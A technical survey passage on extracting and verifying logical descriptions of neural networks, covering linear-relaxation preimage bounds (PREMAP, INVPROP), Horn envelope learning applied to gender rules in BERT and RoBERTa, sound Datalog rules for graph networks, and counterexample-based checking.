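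Fixing units often enlarged the explanations, though it might be expected to shrink them. When Kolárik and colleagues compared "strong" explanations on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation from guiding alone lay inside the corresponding one from fixing every unit. They suggest that the region in which the units keep their states is still large, and that its simpler constraints are easier to generalize. The formula lengths in the earlier experiments also suggest that the original method may already confine an explanation to roughly that region, in which case fixing the units gives up little. The "strong" algorithm may even set the limits closer to the sample than the side condition does. With weaker algorithms, many comparisons were inconclusive.

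These guarantees apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. They also depend on the solver's proof being correct. If the solver outputs a certificate, a separate program can check the proof.

### Small regions and long formulas

Adding A's inequalities can give a region that barely extends beyond the sample, especially when the sample lies far from the decision boundary. For a single threshold unit, if all the inequalities in the sum come from A, the sum requires a score at least as high as the sample's. The sum built from 1110, which has the highest score (4), covers only that applicant, while the sum built from 1000, which has a score of 2, covers all eight approved applicants.

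Weaker interpolants cover more inputs but can be far too long to read. The "weaker" formulas for MNIST average 67,330.6 terms. In the later experiments, an explanation could take tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. Part of this length comes from the side condition. For a network with 14 hidden layers of 50 units, the condition can contain 700 inequalities, each with coefficients for up to 784 pixels.

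Leopardi and colleagues make such formulas easier to interpret by extracting simple shapes from their regions, such as the longest line segment. In one example, with features scaled from 0 to 1, the segment gives the condition that age is at least 0.3 and cholesterol equals 0.24 − 0.096 × age. This condition is still sufficient for the class, but the segment has no volume, so a patient whose cholesterol is slightly off the line does not meet it.

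Coverage also depends on where the process starts. Fixing both units at (1, 1, 3) in the small network excludes every input where h2 is on. The network assigns c1 to some of these inputs, about 8% of the cube, and explaining them requires another sample.

Joining explanations from several samples with "or" covers more inputs. In the loan example, the solver could start with "a and b" for applicant 1110, then search for an approved applicant that the formula misses and explain that one too. Repeating this can give the exact formula made of four abductive explanations. In a large network, each search can be much harder than explaining a sample, because none of the input values are fixed.

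## Bounding the true set from both sides with linear inequalities

A condition generalized from one sample may miss most of the inputs for which the network outputs yes. Linear relaxation instead starts from a box of inputs and encloses the network's score between two linear functions of those inputs, much as 2a + b + c − 1 and 2a + b + c enclosed the loan network's score.

### Two lines around each ReLU

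A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), and its weighted sum z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u while the inputs stay in the box. If u is at most 0, the unit outputs 0 everywhere in the box, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs z. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and its output lies between two lines:

- The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. It is never above the output, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.
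- The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). It meets the output at z = l and z = u and runs above it in between.

The bounds on the score are then computed backward through the layers. The score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. Replacing each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line, gives a lower bound on the score. Negatively weighted outputs need the upper line because raising them lowers the score. The result is a weighted sum of the layer's z values, each of which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the replacement can be repeated until only the inputs remain. Swapping the lines gives the upper bound. The same procedure gives each unit's limits l and u, with the unit's z in place of the score.

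The result is two linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ s(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the box. Here s is the score, and the output is yes when s(x) ≥ 0. Each guarantee has a one-line proof:

- "L(x) ≥ 0" is an under-approximation, because L(x) ≥ 0 implies s(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ 0.
- "U(x) ≥ 0" is an over-approximation, because s(x) ≥ 0 implies U(x) ≥ s(x) ≥ 0.

If several comparisons must hold for a yes, as in the parking task, we bound each comparison separately and join the inequalities with "and". The loan network has no hidden units to relax, so L and U both equal 2a + b + c − d − 2.

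### One unit, worked through

Suppose the score is max(0, x) − 0.5 and x ranges from −1 to 1. The output is yes when x ≥ 0.5. The upper line for max(0, x) is (x + 1)/2, and subtracting 0.5 gives U(x) = x/2, so the over-approximation is "x ≥ 0". It is true on [0, 1], which is twice as long as the network's true set, [0.5, 1].

The under-approximation depends on α:

| α | L(x) ≥ 0 | True on |
|---|---|---|
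| 1 | x − 0.5 ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x − 0.5 ≥ 0 | only x = 1 |
| 0 | −0.5 ≥ 0 | nothing |

All three formulas are sound, but only α = 1 gives the exact one, and α = 0 gives a vacuous one.

Splitting the box at 0 makes both bounds exact for any α. On the left half, the unit outputs 0 and the score is −0.5, so both formulas are false. On the right half, the unit outputs x, and both formulas become "x ≥ 0.5".

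### What a split gains

With more inputs, there are many ways to split. The small network that Kolárik and colleagues use takes three inputs, each from 0 to 4, and assigns class c1 when h1 − 4·h2 ≥ 0, where h1 = max(0, 2x1 + x3) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1 − x3). The sum inside h1 is never negative, but the sum inside h2 ranges from −8 to 4, so only h2 is unstable. Because h2 has a weight of −4, the lower bound on the score uses the upper line of h2. This gives the under-approximation "10x1 − 4x2 + 7x3 ≥ 32".

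One can halve the range of an input or separate the inputs that switch h2 on from those that switch it off. Computing new limits and new lines in each part gives these under-approximations:

| Split | Share of the cube covered |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| x1 at 2 | 54.7% |
| x2 at 2 | 52.0% |
| x3 at 2 | 53.0% |
| h2 on or off | 91.1% |

Splitting on h2 gives the exact formula because no unstable unit is left. Here the over-approximation is exact without a split if α = 1, which gives "6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0". With α = 0, it is "2x1 + x3 ≥ 0", which is true on the whole cube.

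### PREMAP

Zhang and colleagues automate these choices in a method called PREMAP. Its formulas are disjoint unions of polytopes. A polytope is a bounded region described by linear inequalities joined with "and", and the formula joins several polytopes with "or". They do not overlap, so their volumes can simply be added. PREMAP works as follows:

1. Compute L or U for the whole box and use the inequalities as the starting polytope.
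2. Pick the region where the volumes of the polytope and the network's true set differ most.
3. Split that region in two and compute a new polytope for each part.
4. Repeat until the formula reaches a target volume or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Each polytope is sound on its own region, so the formula is sound after every round and the search can stop at any time.

In the parking task, the true set for lot 1 should be the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 1. Before any split, the upper bounds for the three comparisons give:

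- −12.23x1 − x2 + 15.18 ≥ 0
- −0.01x1 − x2 + 1.18 ≥ 0
- −1.06x1 − x2 + 2.24 ≥ 0

Together they enclose an area of about 1.39, while the lot's area is only 1. Two of the three lower bounds are "−4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0" and "0.33x1 − x2 + 0.63 ≥ 0". These two alone limit the under-approximation within the lot to an area of about 0.64.

**Input splits.** An input split halves the range of one feature. A common rule is to cut the longest side of the box, but the sides of the cube above are all equal. PREMAP tries every feature and compares the resulting polytopes. In early rounds the polytopes are often empty whichever feature it cuts, so it also considers how close the sampled points are to satisfying the inequalities. On three control tasks, this change reduced the number of polytopes in under-approximations by 43.6% on average and the computing time by 51.0%.

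A ReLU split separates the inputs where an unstable unit's pre-activation z is negative from those where it is not. PREMAP chooses the unit that divides a sample of points most evenly. The split also helps with other units. Where z ≤ 0, a lower bound on the score stays valid after adding βz for any β ≥ 0, because βz is never positive. PREMAP adjusts β to enlarge the polytope.

The boundary z = 0 is flat for a unit in the first hidden layer, but it usually bends for a deeper unit, so no single linear inequality describes it. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a plane between a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on z. They note that any such plane keeps the polytopes disjoint, but that alone does not make an under-approximation sound. For example, if the score is 1 − 2·max(0, z), it equals 1 wherever the unit is off, so the lower-bound inequality for that part is always true. If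 the plane puts a point with z = 1 in that part, the formula is true there although the real score is −1. An under-approximation therefore needs an inequality that guarantees z ≤ 0 in that part, even if this leaves a gap between the two polytopes. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, the 2025 successor to PREMAP, keeps the exact condition on z in its description of each region, which is sound but requires computing part of the network to check.

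### Maximizing volume from samples

PREMAP also has to choose α for each unstable unit. Verifiers usually choose it to improve the bound at the worst point in a region, whereas PREMAP chooses it to maximize an under-approximation's volume or minimize an over-approximation's. Computing a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates it by drawing random points and counting how many fall inside.

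A count changes in jumps, so its slope can't guide an optimizer. In the single-unit example above, the formula is never true when α is below 0.5, so small changes to α leave the count at zero. PREMAP therefore replaces the inside-or-outside test with a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula requires L1(x), ..., LK(x) all to be at least 0, so PREMAP applies the sigmoid to the smallest of them, which it approximates with the smooth function −log(e^(−L1) + ... + e^(−LK)). The smoothed volume in the example rises steadily with α, so the optimizer moves towards α = 1.

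Sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line and every split covers the whole region. The sampled points only help to choose among sound formulas, so a poor sample leads to a formula that is looser but still sound. However, the reported coverage, the formula's volume divided by the true set's, is an estimate from samples.

Volume can also be the wrong goal when the inputs are 0 or 1. The score a + max(0, b + c − 1) − 1 gives a yes on the five of eight 0/1 inputs where "a or (b and c)" is true. With α = 0, the under-approximation is "a ≥ 1", and with α = 1, it is "a + b + c ≥ 2". Each covers four of the five inputs, and joining them with "or" covers all five. But if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, "a ≥ 1" has no volume, while "a + b + c ≥ 2" has the same volume as the true set. An optimizer that maximizes volume would choose α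 = 1 and miss the applicant who has only a steady income.

### Earlier methods

In 2019, Dathathri, Gao and Murray approximated the inputs that produce a given output using inverse abstraction, which works back through the layers with Craig interpolants. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) reports that the running time of inverse abstraction grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

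Kotha and colleagues compute their over-approximations for steering an object around an obstacle using INVPROP, short for inverse propagation. The method picks a direction c and computes a lower bound m on c·x over all inputs x that lead to the given output, so every such input satisfies "c·x ≥ m". Repeating this for many directions and joining the inequalities with "and" gives an over-approximation.

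INVPROP also uses the output condition to tighten the limits on hidden units. In the single-unit example, one round gives the bound x ≥ 0 for every yes-input. An over-approximation only has to contain the yes-inputs, so the next round can assume that x is between 0 and 1. The unit is then stable, and the bound becomes x ≥ 0.5, which is exact without a split. For the steering problem ten steps back, INVPROP took 17.9 seconds to compute a set 1.46 times as large as the true one. The best earlier method took 42.9 seconds and produced a set about 4,000 times too large.

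This trick does not work directly for under-approximations, which must exclude every no-input. One can instead over-approximate the set of no-inputs and negate the resulting formula, but the negated formula then describes the complement of a union of polytopes.

### Control tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP with input splits on five small control tasks. For the first two tasks in the table, it stopped at 90% coverage for under-approximations and 110% for over-approximations. For the other three, it stopped at 75% and 125%. The first two tasks' figures are averages over several networks or outputs, while the other three tasks' figures are for the widest input range tested. Each result lists coverage, number of polytopes and time.

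| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choosing a parking lot | 2 | 20 | 94.5%, 4, 1.1 s | 108.1%, 4, 1.1 s |
| avoiding aircraft collisions | 4 | 21 | 90.8%, 15, 10.8 s | 104.1%, 1, 1.0 s |
| balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 75.5%, 66, 30.6 s | 124.6%, 22, 11.5 s |
| landing on the moon | 8 | 128 | 75.1%, 97, 76.2 s | 124.9%, 90, 72.3 s |
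| flying alongside a lead aircraft | 8 | 512 | 75.0%, 677, 589.9 s | 124.4%, 43, 41.5 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes on average for the parking network and needed 13 polytopes. INVPROP over-approximated the network's true sets slightly faster and more tightly than PREMAP, with a coverage of 105.9% in 0.8 seconds.

An over-approximation can meet its coverage target without excluding any inputs. If the network outputs yes on at least 80% of the box, the whole box meets a 125% target. This happened in an image experiment with PREMAP, where Zhang and colleagues had to lower the target to 110% or 105% to get a formula that excluded anything.

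### The 2025 successor

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* describes PREMAP2, which changes how the search chooses units to split. It mainly picks units whose linear bounds are far from their real output, rather than units that divide the sample evenly. It also draws new samples when a region has too few left and skips the computationally intensive optimization where the samples suggest it wouldn't help. In tests that switched off one improvement at a time, the new way of choosing units helped most.

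The comparison on control tasks ran both versions with ReLU splits and a ten-minute limit. For under-approximations, the original reached coverage of 26.6% on the pole task, 48.8% on the moon landing task and 0.0% on the flying task. On the same tasks, PREMAP2 reached 77.6% in 21 seconds, 75.0% in 30 seconds and 46.5% in ten minutes. These figures exaggerate the difference because input splits suit such tasks better. With input splits, the original had reached 75.1% on the flying task in about three minutes, though on different hardware.

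The larger advance was on images. The successor's tests used 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs of traffic signs, in which a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. The aim was to cover at least 90% of the patches that leave the classification correct. ProbSpec, a competing method, splits only on inputs. The table gives the share of cases that each method completed within ten minutes.

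| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |

Some of these cases needed no split. Of the rest, PREMAP2 completed 79% for the fully connected network and 68% for the convolutional one.

PREMAP2 can also under-approximate the set of inputs that Kotha and colleagues' classifier accepts as familiar. This identifies inputs that the classifier certainly accepts, whereas their over-approximation only identifies inputs that it certainly flags.

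To prove that a network discriminates by at least some margin, one needs an under-approximation for the favoured group and an over-approximation for the other. One network in the successor's experiments predicts high income from five features that do not include sex. On average, the approximations gave at least 66.9% for men and at most 53.2% for women, a gap of at least 13.7 percentage points. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* concludes that the network always violates a limit of 15 points. The average bounds do not establish this, since they only place the gap between 13.7 and 17.4 points.

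### Where high dimension defeats the method

As the number of inputs grows, input splits become impractical before ReLU splits do. Halving every side of a box with n inputs produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, and for an image with 784 pixels, a single cut narrows only one pixel's range. Trying all 784 cuts to find the best one can also exceed a graphics card's memory. With few inputs, however, one cut can stabilize several ReLU units. In a narrow version of the flying task, PREMAP needed 2 polytopes with input splits and 226 with ReLU splits.

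ReLU splits do not depend directly on the number of inputs, but each one targets a single unit, and the number of possible on/off combinations doubles with every unstable unit. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units and input pixel values from 0 to 1. Their under-approximations describe changes to an image that provably leave its classification correct.

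| Pixels that may change | Coverage | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| all, by at most 0.06 | 100% | 2 | 3 s |
| all, by at most 0.09 | 75.1% | 563 | 366 s |
| 3 × 3 in the centre, to any value | 100% | 1 | 3 s |
| 4 × 4 in the centre, to any value | 42.7% | 678 | 514 s |
| 7 × 7 in a corner, to any value | 86.1% | 7 | 6 s |
| 8 × 7 in a corner, to any value | 21.4% | 954 | 677 s |

The method can handle small changes to all 784 pixels but not arbitrary changes to 16 pixels in the centre. Large changes make more units unstable, and central pixels probably affect more units than those in a corner. Small changes to every pixel also quickly become difficult as the limit on each pixel's change increases. Raising it from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the region by about 10⁵². The number of polytopes rose from 2 to 247 without the β terms, and to 40 with them.

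Convolutional networks are harder still, even when they have fewer weights than a fully connected network, because they apply the same weights at many positions in the image. The first layer alone of the convolutional network that PREMAP2 handled has 28,800 ReLU outputs. The tests used patches of at most 36 pixels, yet PREMAP2 ran out of time on 30% of the under-approximations.

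## Extracting if-then rules

Linear bounds can take hundreds of polytopes to describe a true set, so researchers who want a description people can read often extract if-then rules instead. Rules that describe the accepted inputs, such as "if an approved applicant has missed a payment, they have a steady income", over-approximate the true set. If a rule ends with the output, as in "if an applicant has a steady income and savings, the network approves them", its conditions under-approximate the set.

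### Learning rules by querying a network

In 1992, Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published an algorithm that learns an unknown Horn formula from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the formula is true on a given input. An equivalence query tests a guessed formula and returns either "yes" or an input on which the guess is wrong.

If a network replaces the unknown formula, a membership query is one run of the network. But few networks compute a Horn formula, and on other targets the 1992 algorithm may never stop. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that always stops. This version learns the network's Horn envelope, another name for the least Horn upper bound. For the loan network, the envelope is "d implies a".

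The program keeps a list of accepted inputs and a list of refused inputs, and it writes one rule for each refused input. The "if" part contains the variables that are 1 in the refused input. The "then" part contains the variables that are 1 in every listed accepted input that meets the "if" part. If no listed accepted input meets it, the rule forbids its conditions from occurring together. The program then repeats these steps:

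1. It submits the current rules as an equivalence query and stops if the reply is "yes".
2. If the counterexample is an input that the network accepts, the program adds it to the accepted list. This weakens every rule that the input violates.
3. If the network refuses the counterexample, the program computes its bitwise AND with each listed refused input in turn. When the AND has fewer 1s than the listed input and a membership query confirms that the network refuses it too, the AND replaces the listed input, and the rule loses some of its conditions. If no replacement is possible, the counterexample joins the list.

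One possible run on the loan network goes as follows:

| Query | Current rules | True on | Approved inputs missed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (always true) | 16 | 0 | 0011, refused |
| 2 | not (c and d) | 12 | 2 | 0101, refused |
| 3 | not d | 8 | 3 | 1111, approved |
| 4 | d implies (a and b and c) | 9 | 2 | 1011, approved |
| 5 | d implies (a and c) | 10 | 1 | 1101, approved |
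| 6 | d implies a | 12 | 0 | none |

After the second query, the program computes 0011 AND 0101 = 0001, which the network also rejects, so the condition shrinks from "c and d" to "d". The next three counterexamples weaken the conclusion. Only the first and last formulas in the table are over-approximations, and the first is vacuous. The formulas in between exclude some inputs that the network accepts, because the program always writes the strongest rule that fits the accepted inputs it has seen.

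The 1992 algorithm can run forever because of refused inputs like 1001, which no Horn over-approximation can exclude. The algorithm may add a rule against 1001, remove it when the approved inputs 1011 and 1101 turn up, and then receive 1001 as a counterexample again. Blum and colleagues' program detects that 1001 is the bitwise AND of approved inputs it has already received. It adds the clause "if a and d, then b or c", which is false only on 1001, so the same counterexample cannot return. The clause is not Horn, and the program leaves it out of the final result. If the program kept such clauses and continued until it agreed with the network on every input, it would produce an exact formula.

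If the envelope has n variables and r rules and accepts k refused inputs, the method provably needs at most (2n + 1)(r + k) equivalence queries and (n + 1)(r + k)² membership queries. For the loan network, n is 4, r is 1 and k is 4, so the limits are 45 and 125, while testing every input takes only 16 runs. The method is more useful when n is large and k is small, but in the worst case k grows exponentially with n.

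A much faster general method is unlikely. Blum and colleagues prove that learning Horn envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning arbitrary propositional formulas in clause form from the same queries. Their proof pairs each variable with another that stands for its negation. Every clause then has a Horn version, so the envelope is enough to recover the original formula exactly.

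### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

Nobody can run a large network on every input to answer an equivalence query, so Blum and colleagues compare the current rules with the network on a batch of random inputs. The program stops if they find no disagreement, other than on refused inputs that no Horn rule can exclude. If the batch is large enough, the rules are probably wrong on only a small share of inputs. But if they exclude even one accepted input, they are not an over-approximation.

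Suppose a threshold unit outputs yes when at least 19 of its 20 inputs are 1. It accepts 21 of 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a random batch of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing only rejected ones. ANDing these rejected inputs together quickly empties the rule's condition, which leaves the formula "never true". It agrees with the unit on 99.998% of inputs, so the program will usually stop there. The learned formula excludes all 21 accepted inputs, although the unit's real Horn envelope is "always true".

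A false rule makes an over-approximation unsound, but a missing rule only makes it looser, so the rules can be checked separately and the false ones deleted. In the fifth row of the table, "d implies (a and c)" combines "d implies a" with "d implies c". The approved applicant 1101 is a counterexample to "d implies c", and deleting that rule gives the envelope.

### Gender rules in four language models

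Blum and colleagues tested the approach on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in missing words, each in a smaller and a larger version. The models had to supply the first word of sentences such as "... was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". An input has 26 yes/no variables: 5 for the period of birth, 9 for the continent, 10 for the occupation and 2 for gender. At most one variable in each group is true. The network "accepts" an input if the pronoun it fills in, "He" or "She", matches the input's gender.

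The researchers limited each run to 50, 100 or 200 sampled equivalence queries and repeated it ten times. With 200 queries, every run on every model produced the same five rules, which exclude female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers, and male nurses. If the first rule is true, the model never fills in "She" for a priest, whatever the period and continent.

Because the number of queries was limited, a run could end before the rules were finished. With 100 queries, seven of ten runs on the larger RoBERTa produced the rule that a male singer was born before 1875. This rule is false if the model fills in "He" for even one singer born later, so the program may not yet have weakened the rule's conclusion enough.

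Ten runs with the same result are good evidence for the five rules, but a complete check was feasible. Each group of variables can also be empty, so there are 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 possible sentences, and only 60 of them concern priests. Running a model on all 660 would prove or refute every rule. The runs with 200 queries took an average of 12 to 16 hours each.

### Datalog rules for graph networks

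A knowledge graph stores facts about people or things and the relations between them. Graph neural networks predict facts that are missing from it. Such a network gives each node a list of numbers, called channels, which start at 1 for each property the node has and 0 for each property it lacks. In each layer, the network combines a node's own numbers with those of its neighbours, using separate weights for each relation. It predicts a property for a node if that property's channel in the last layer reaches a threshold. To predict relations, it uses extra nodes that represent pairs of people or things.

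A Datalog rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, and its variables can stand for any node. For example, "if guarantor(x, y) and income(y), then approved(x)" applies to every applicant x who has a guarantor y with an income. The conditions can require that two variables stand for different nodes, but not that a fact be absent.

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues call a rule sound for a model if the model predicts every fact that the rule derives on every possible graph. A sound rule is an under-approximation of the model if we treat a graph and a candidate fact together as the input. There are infinitely many inputs because a graph can have any number of nodes.

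A finite check is still possible if the network is monotone, meaning that adding facts to the graph can never remove a prediction. A network is monotone when it adds up the numbers from each node's neighbours and has no negative weights. The check runs the network on each of the smallest graphs that satisfy the rule's conditions. If the network predicts the conclusion on all of them, it also predicts it on every larger graph that contains one of them.

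Suppose a network approves x when at least two of x's guarantors have an income. The candidate rule is "if guarantor(x, y), income(y), guarantor(x, z) and income(z), then approved(x)". This rule is unsound because y and z can be the same person, so it approves x even when only one guarantor has an income, and the network does not. Adding the condition "y is not z" makes the rule sound.

Negative weights can break monotonicity. Suppose each guarantor with debts lowers the score by 0.1. One can then take any graph that satisfies a rule's conditions and add indebted guarantors until the score falls below 2, so no Datalog rule for approval is sound. Morris and colleagues call an output channel unbounded if they can lower its value without limit by attaching copies of a node through a chain of relations. They search for a suitable node and chain by random sampling. Finding one proves that no rule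 for that channel is sound, but a failed search is inconclusive.

Their analysis also finds channels that are monotone despite having some negative weights, for example because two negative weights cancel out. The finite check works for these channels too.

### High accuracy without a sound rule

Morris and colleagues trained R-GCN, a widely used type of graph network, on data to which they had added the consequences of simple rules, including rules where one relation implies another and rules where a relation is symmetric. In every trained R-GCN, all output channels were unbounded, so none of the networks had any sound Datalog rules. The highest accuracy among the networks was 99.66%.

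They then trained networks, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The last column gives the share of the inserted rules that were sound for these networks.

| Source and inserted rules | Accuracy of R-GCN | Accuracy without negative weights | Inserted rules that became sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, implication | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
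| WordNet, implication, many examples | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, implication | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| Freebase, implication, many examples | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |

Removing negative weights costs little here because all the inserted rules are monotone. Other data included rules with exceptions, of the form "if R(x, y) and not S(y, z), then T(x, y)". For these, Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise: after each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels was monotone. On one WordNet dataset with both kinds of rule, accuracy fell as more of the monotone rules became sound:

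| Training | Accuracy | Monotone inserted rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% |
| more than 0% of channels monotone | 79.5% | 0% |
| more than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| more than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| no negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

On three standard benchmarks without inserted rules, removing negative weights raised accuracy, in one case from 60.4% to 91.9%. Part of this gain may come from the decision threshold, because the validation data contained few examples useful for choosing it.

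The number of sound rules can also be misleading. On a Freebase benchmark, the network without negative weights had 13,640 sound rules with one condition, but 69% of its output channels did not depend on the input. If such a channel is always above the threshold, every rule with the corresponding conclusion is sound, whatever its conditions.

The finding that R-GCN has no sound rules depends on requiring a rule to hold on every possible graph. In the example with indebted guarantors, one possible rule is that three different guarantors with an income lead to approval. This rule fails if x has 11 guarantors, all with debts, because the score is then 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, but it holds on every graph in which nobody has more than 10 guarantors. Some R-GCN rules might likewise hold on all graphs of a realistic size, and Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

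### Networks that average their neighbours

Many graph networks average the numbers from a node's neighbours instead of adding them. Averaging can break monotonicity even without negative weights. Suppose a network approves applicant x when at least half of x's guarantors have an income. If x has only one guarantor, who has an income, the network approves x. Adding two guarantors with no income lowers the share to a third, so the network rejects x.

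In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) consider a broad class of monotone rules, whose conditions can include "at least three neighbours with property A". They prove that if such a rule is sound for an averaging network without negative weights, simpler sound rules cover every case in which it applies. The simpler rules can mention node x's own properties and whether x has any neighbour through a given relation, but nothing about that neighbour.

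For instance, suppose the rule "if x has a guarantor with an income, approve x" is sound for some network. If x has one such guarantor and m others with no recorded properties, the rule still applies, so the network must approve x for every m. As m grows, the average approaches the value for a single guarantor with no recorded properties. A score exactly at the threshold counts as yes, so the network must approve x in that case too. The rule "if x has a guarantor, approve x" is therefore also sound.

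Given this result, one can check a rule by running the network once on a graph in which x has the required properties and is linked by the required relations to a single neighbour with no properties. Morris and Horrocks searched for sound rules in this way on seven datasets. On three of them, they limited the number of conditions to four for LUBM (a dataset about universities), one for the Freebase benchmark and two for NELL. The counts are averages over five training runs.

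| Dataset | Accuracy with any weights | Accuracy without negative weights | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WordNet, implication | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WordNet, symmetry | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WordNet, rules with exceptions added | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| Freebase benchmark | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
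| WordNet benchmark | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| NELL benchmark | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

One of the LUBM rules without conditions is that everything is a publication. Because this rule is an under-approximation, it proves that the network predicts "publication" for every node of every graph, so "always true" is the exact formula for that output. The network's accuracy of 91.5% did not reveal this fault.

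On the WordNet data with symmetric relations, the averaging network was 100% accurate but had almost no sound rules. When such a network predicts relations, its sound monotone rules can only combine relations between the same two things in the same order, such as "if R(x, y) and S(x, y), then T(x, y)", so they cannot express "if R(x, y), then R(y, x)". All the inserted symmetry rules were sound for the networks that add up their neighbours' values, and Morris and Horrocks suggest that these networks may be preferable when someone needs provable rules.

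Any single prediction of an averaging network still has a sound explanation. The explanation describes everything around the node that the network's layers can reach, and it limits the number of neighbours because extra ones could dilute the average. For the LUBM predictions, these explanations had 25 conditions on average, but one of the simple rules was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

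### Rules judged only by agreement

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, an extractor designed to work on large networks, including transformers, but with no guarantee in either direction. For each class, NeuroLogic selects the units in one layer that best separate that class from the others and gives each a threshold. A unit at or above its threshold counts as true. NeuroLogic then records which of the selected units are true for each training example of the class and joins these patterns with "or".

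At this stage, the formula is true on every training example of the class, but it can also be true on examples of other classes and false on new examples of the class that have an unfamiliar pattern. A decision-tree algorithm then shortens the formula, which can introduce more errors of both kinds. Finally, NeuroLogic translates the conditions on hidden units into conditions on the input, and this translation is also approximate.

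NeuroLogic's rules agreed with the network on 90.3% to 92.7% of test inputs across four small datasets. Two earlier extractors did about as well, at 87% to 95%, but took longer and produced longer clauses. NeuroLogic's rules therefore describe the network's usual behaviour, but they do not determine its output for any particular input.

A formula can also agree closely with the network and still be useless. One of the four datasets distinguishes two types of breast tumour, and only 8.7% of its cases are positive. If the test set has the same proportions, the formula "never true" is right in 91.3% of cases. NeuroLogic's rules were right in 90.7% and agreed with the network in 92.0%. If the network also outputs yes in about 8.7% of cases, "never true" would agree with it in about 91%.

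For a transformer with 66 million parameters that sorts tweets into four emotions, Geng and colleagues report accuracy instead of fidelity. The rules for the last layer were right on 80.58% of tweets and the network on 80.59%, but the two could still disagree on up to 38.8% of tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones. The rules also use thresholds on hidden units, so applying them requires running most of the network. A version for the "sadness" class that used only words had an F1 score of 0.499 out of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall).

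Keeping only the alternatives that provably guarantee the class on the whole domain would turn such rules into an under-approximation. A high fidelity score may help choose which alternatives to check first, but each one still needs a proof.

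## Proving or refuting the claim

A claim that a formula over-approximates or under-approximates a network is true exactly when it has no counterexample. One can therefore turn each claim into a search:

| Claim about formula F | A counterexample is an input in D where |
|---|---|
| F is an over-approximation | the network outputs yes and F is false |
| F is an under-approximation | F is true and the network outputs no |
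| F is exact | either of these happens |

Proving that a formula is exact requires both searches. For the formula "a" in the loan example, each search finds a counterexample. To test "a" as an over-approximation, we set a to 0 and look for an applicant for whom the network outputs yes. The network's condition, 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2, becomes b + c − d ≥ 2, which only applicant 0110 satisfies. To test "a" as an under-approximation, we set a to 1 and look for an applicant for whom the network outputs no. Only applicant 1001 has a score below 2.

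Verifiers usually report the result of a search for counterexamples, not whether the claim is true. In the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each specification defines what counts as a counterexample. "Sat" means a verifier found one, so the claim is false, and "unsat" means none exist, so the claim is true.

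### Checking one piece at a time

Many under-approximations join alternatives, such as rules or polytopes, with "or". The formula "F1 or F2" is an under-approximation exactly when F1 and F2 both are, because any input that makes the formula true while the network outputs no also makes F1 or F2 true. One can therefore check each alternative separately. The same holds for the conditions in an over-approximation of the form "F1 and F2", because any input that makes the formula false while the network outputs yes also makes F1 or F2 false.

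To repair "a" as an over-approximation, we have to add an alternative that is true on 0110. Adding "b and c and not d" gives a formula that is true on 9 inputs, and adding the shorter "b and c" gives one that is true on 10. The second formula, "a or (b and c)", is equivalent to "(a or b) and (a or c)", which takes two checks:

- If "a or b" is false, a and b are 0. The score is c − d, which is at most 1, so the network outputs no.
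- If "a or c" is false, a and c are 0. The score is b − d, which is also at most 1.

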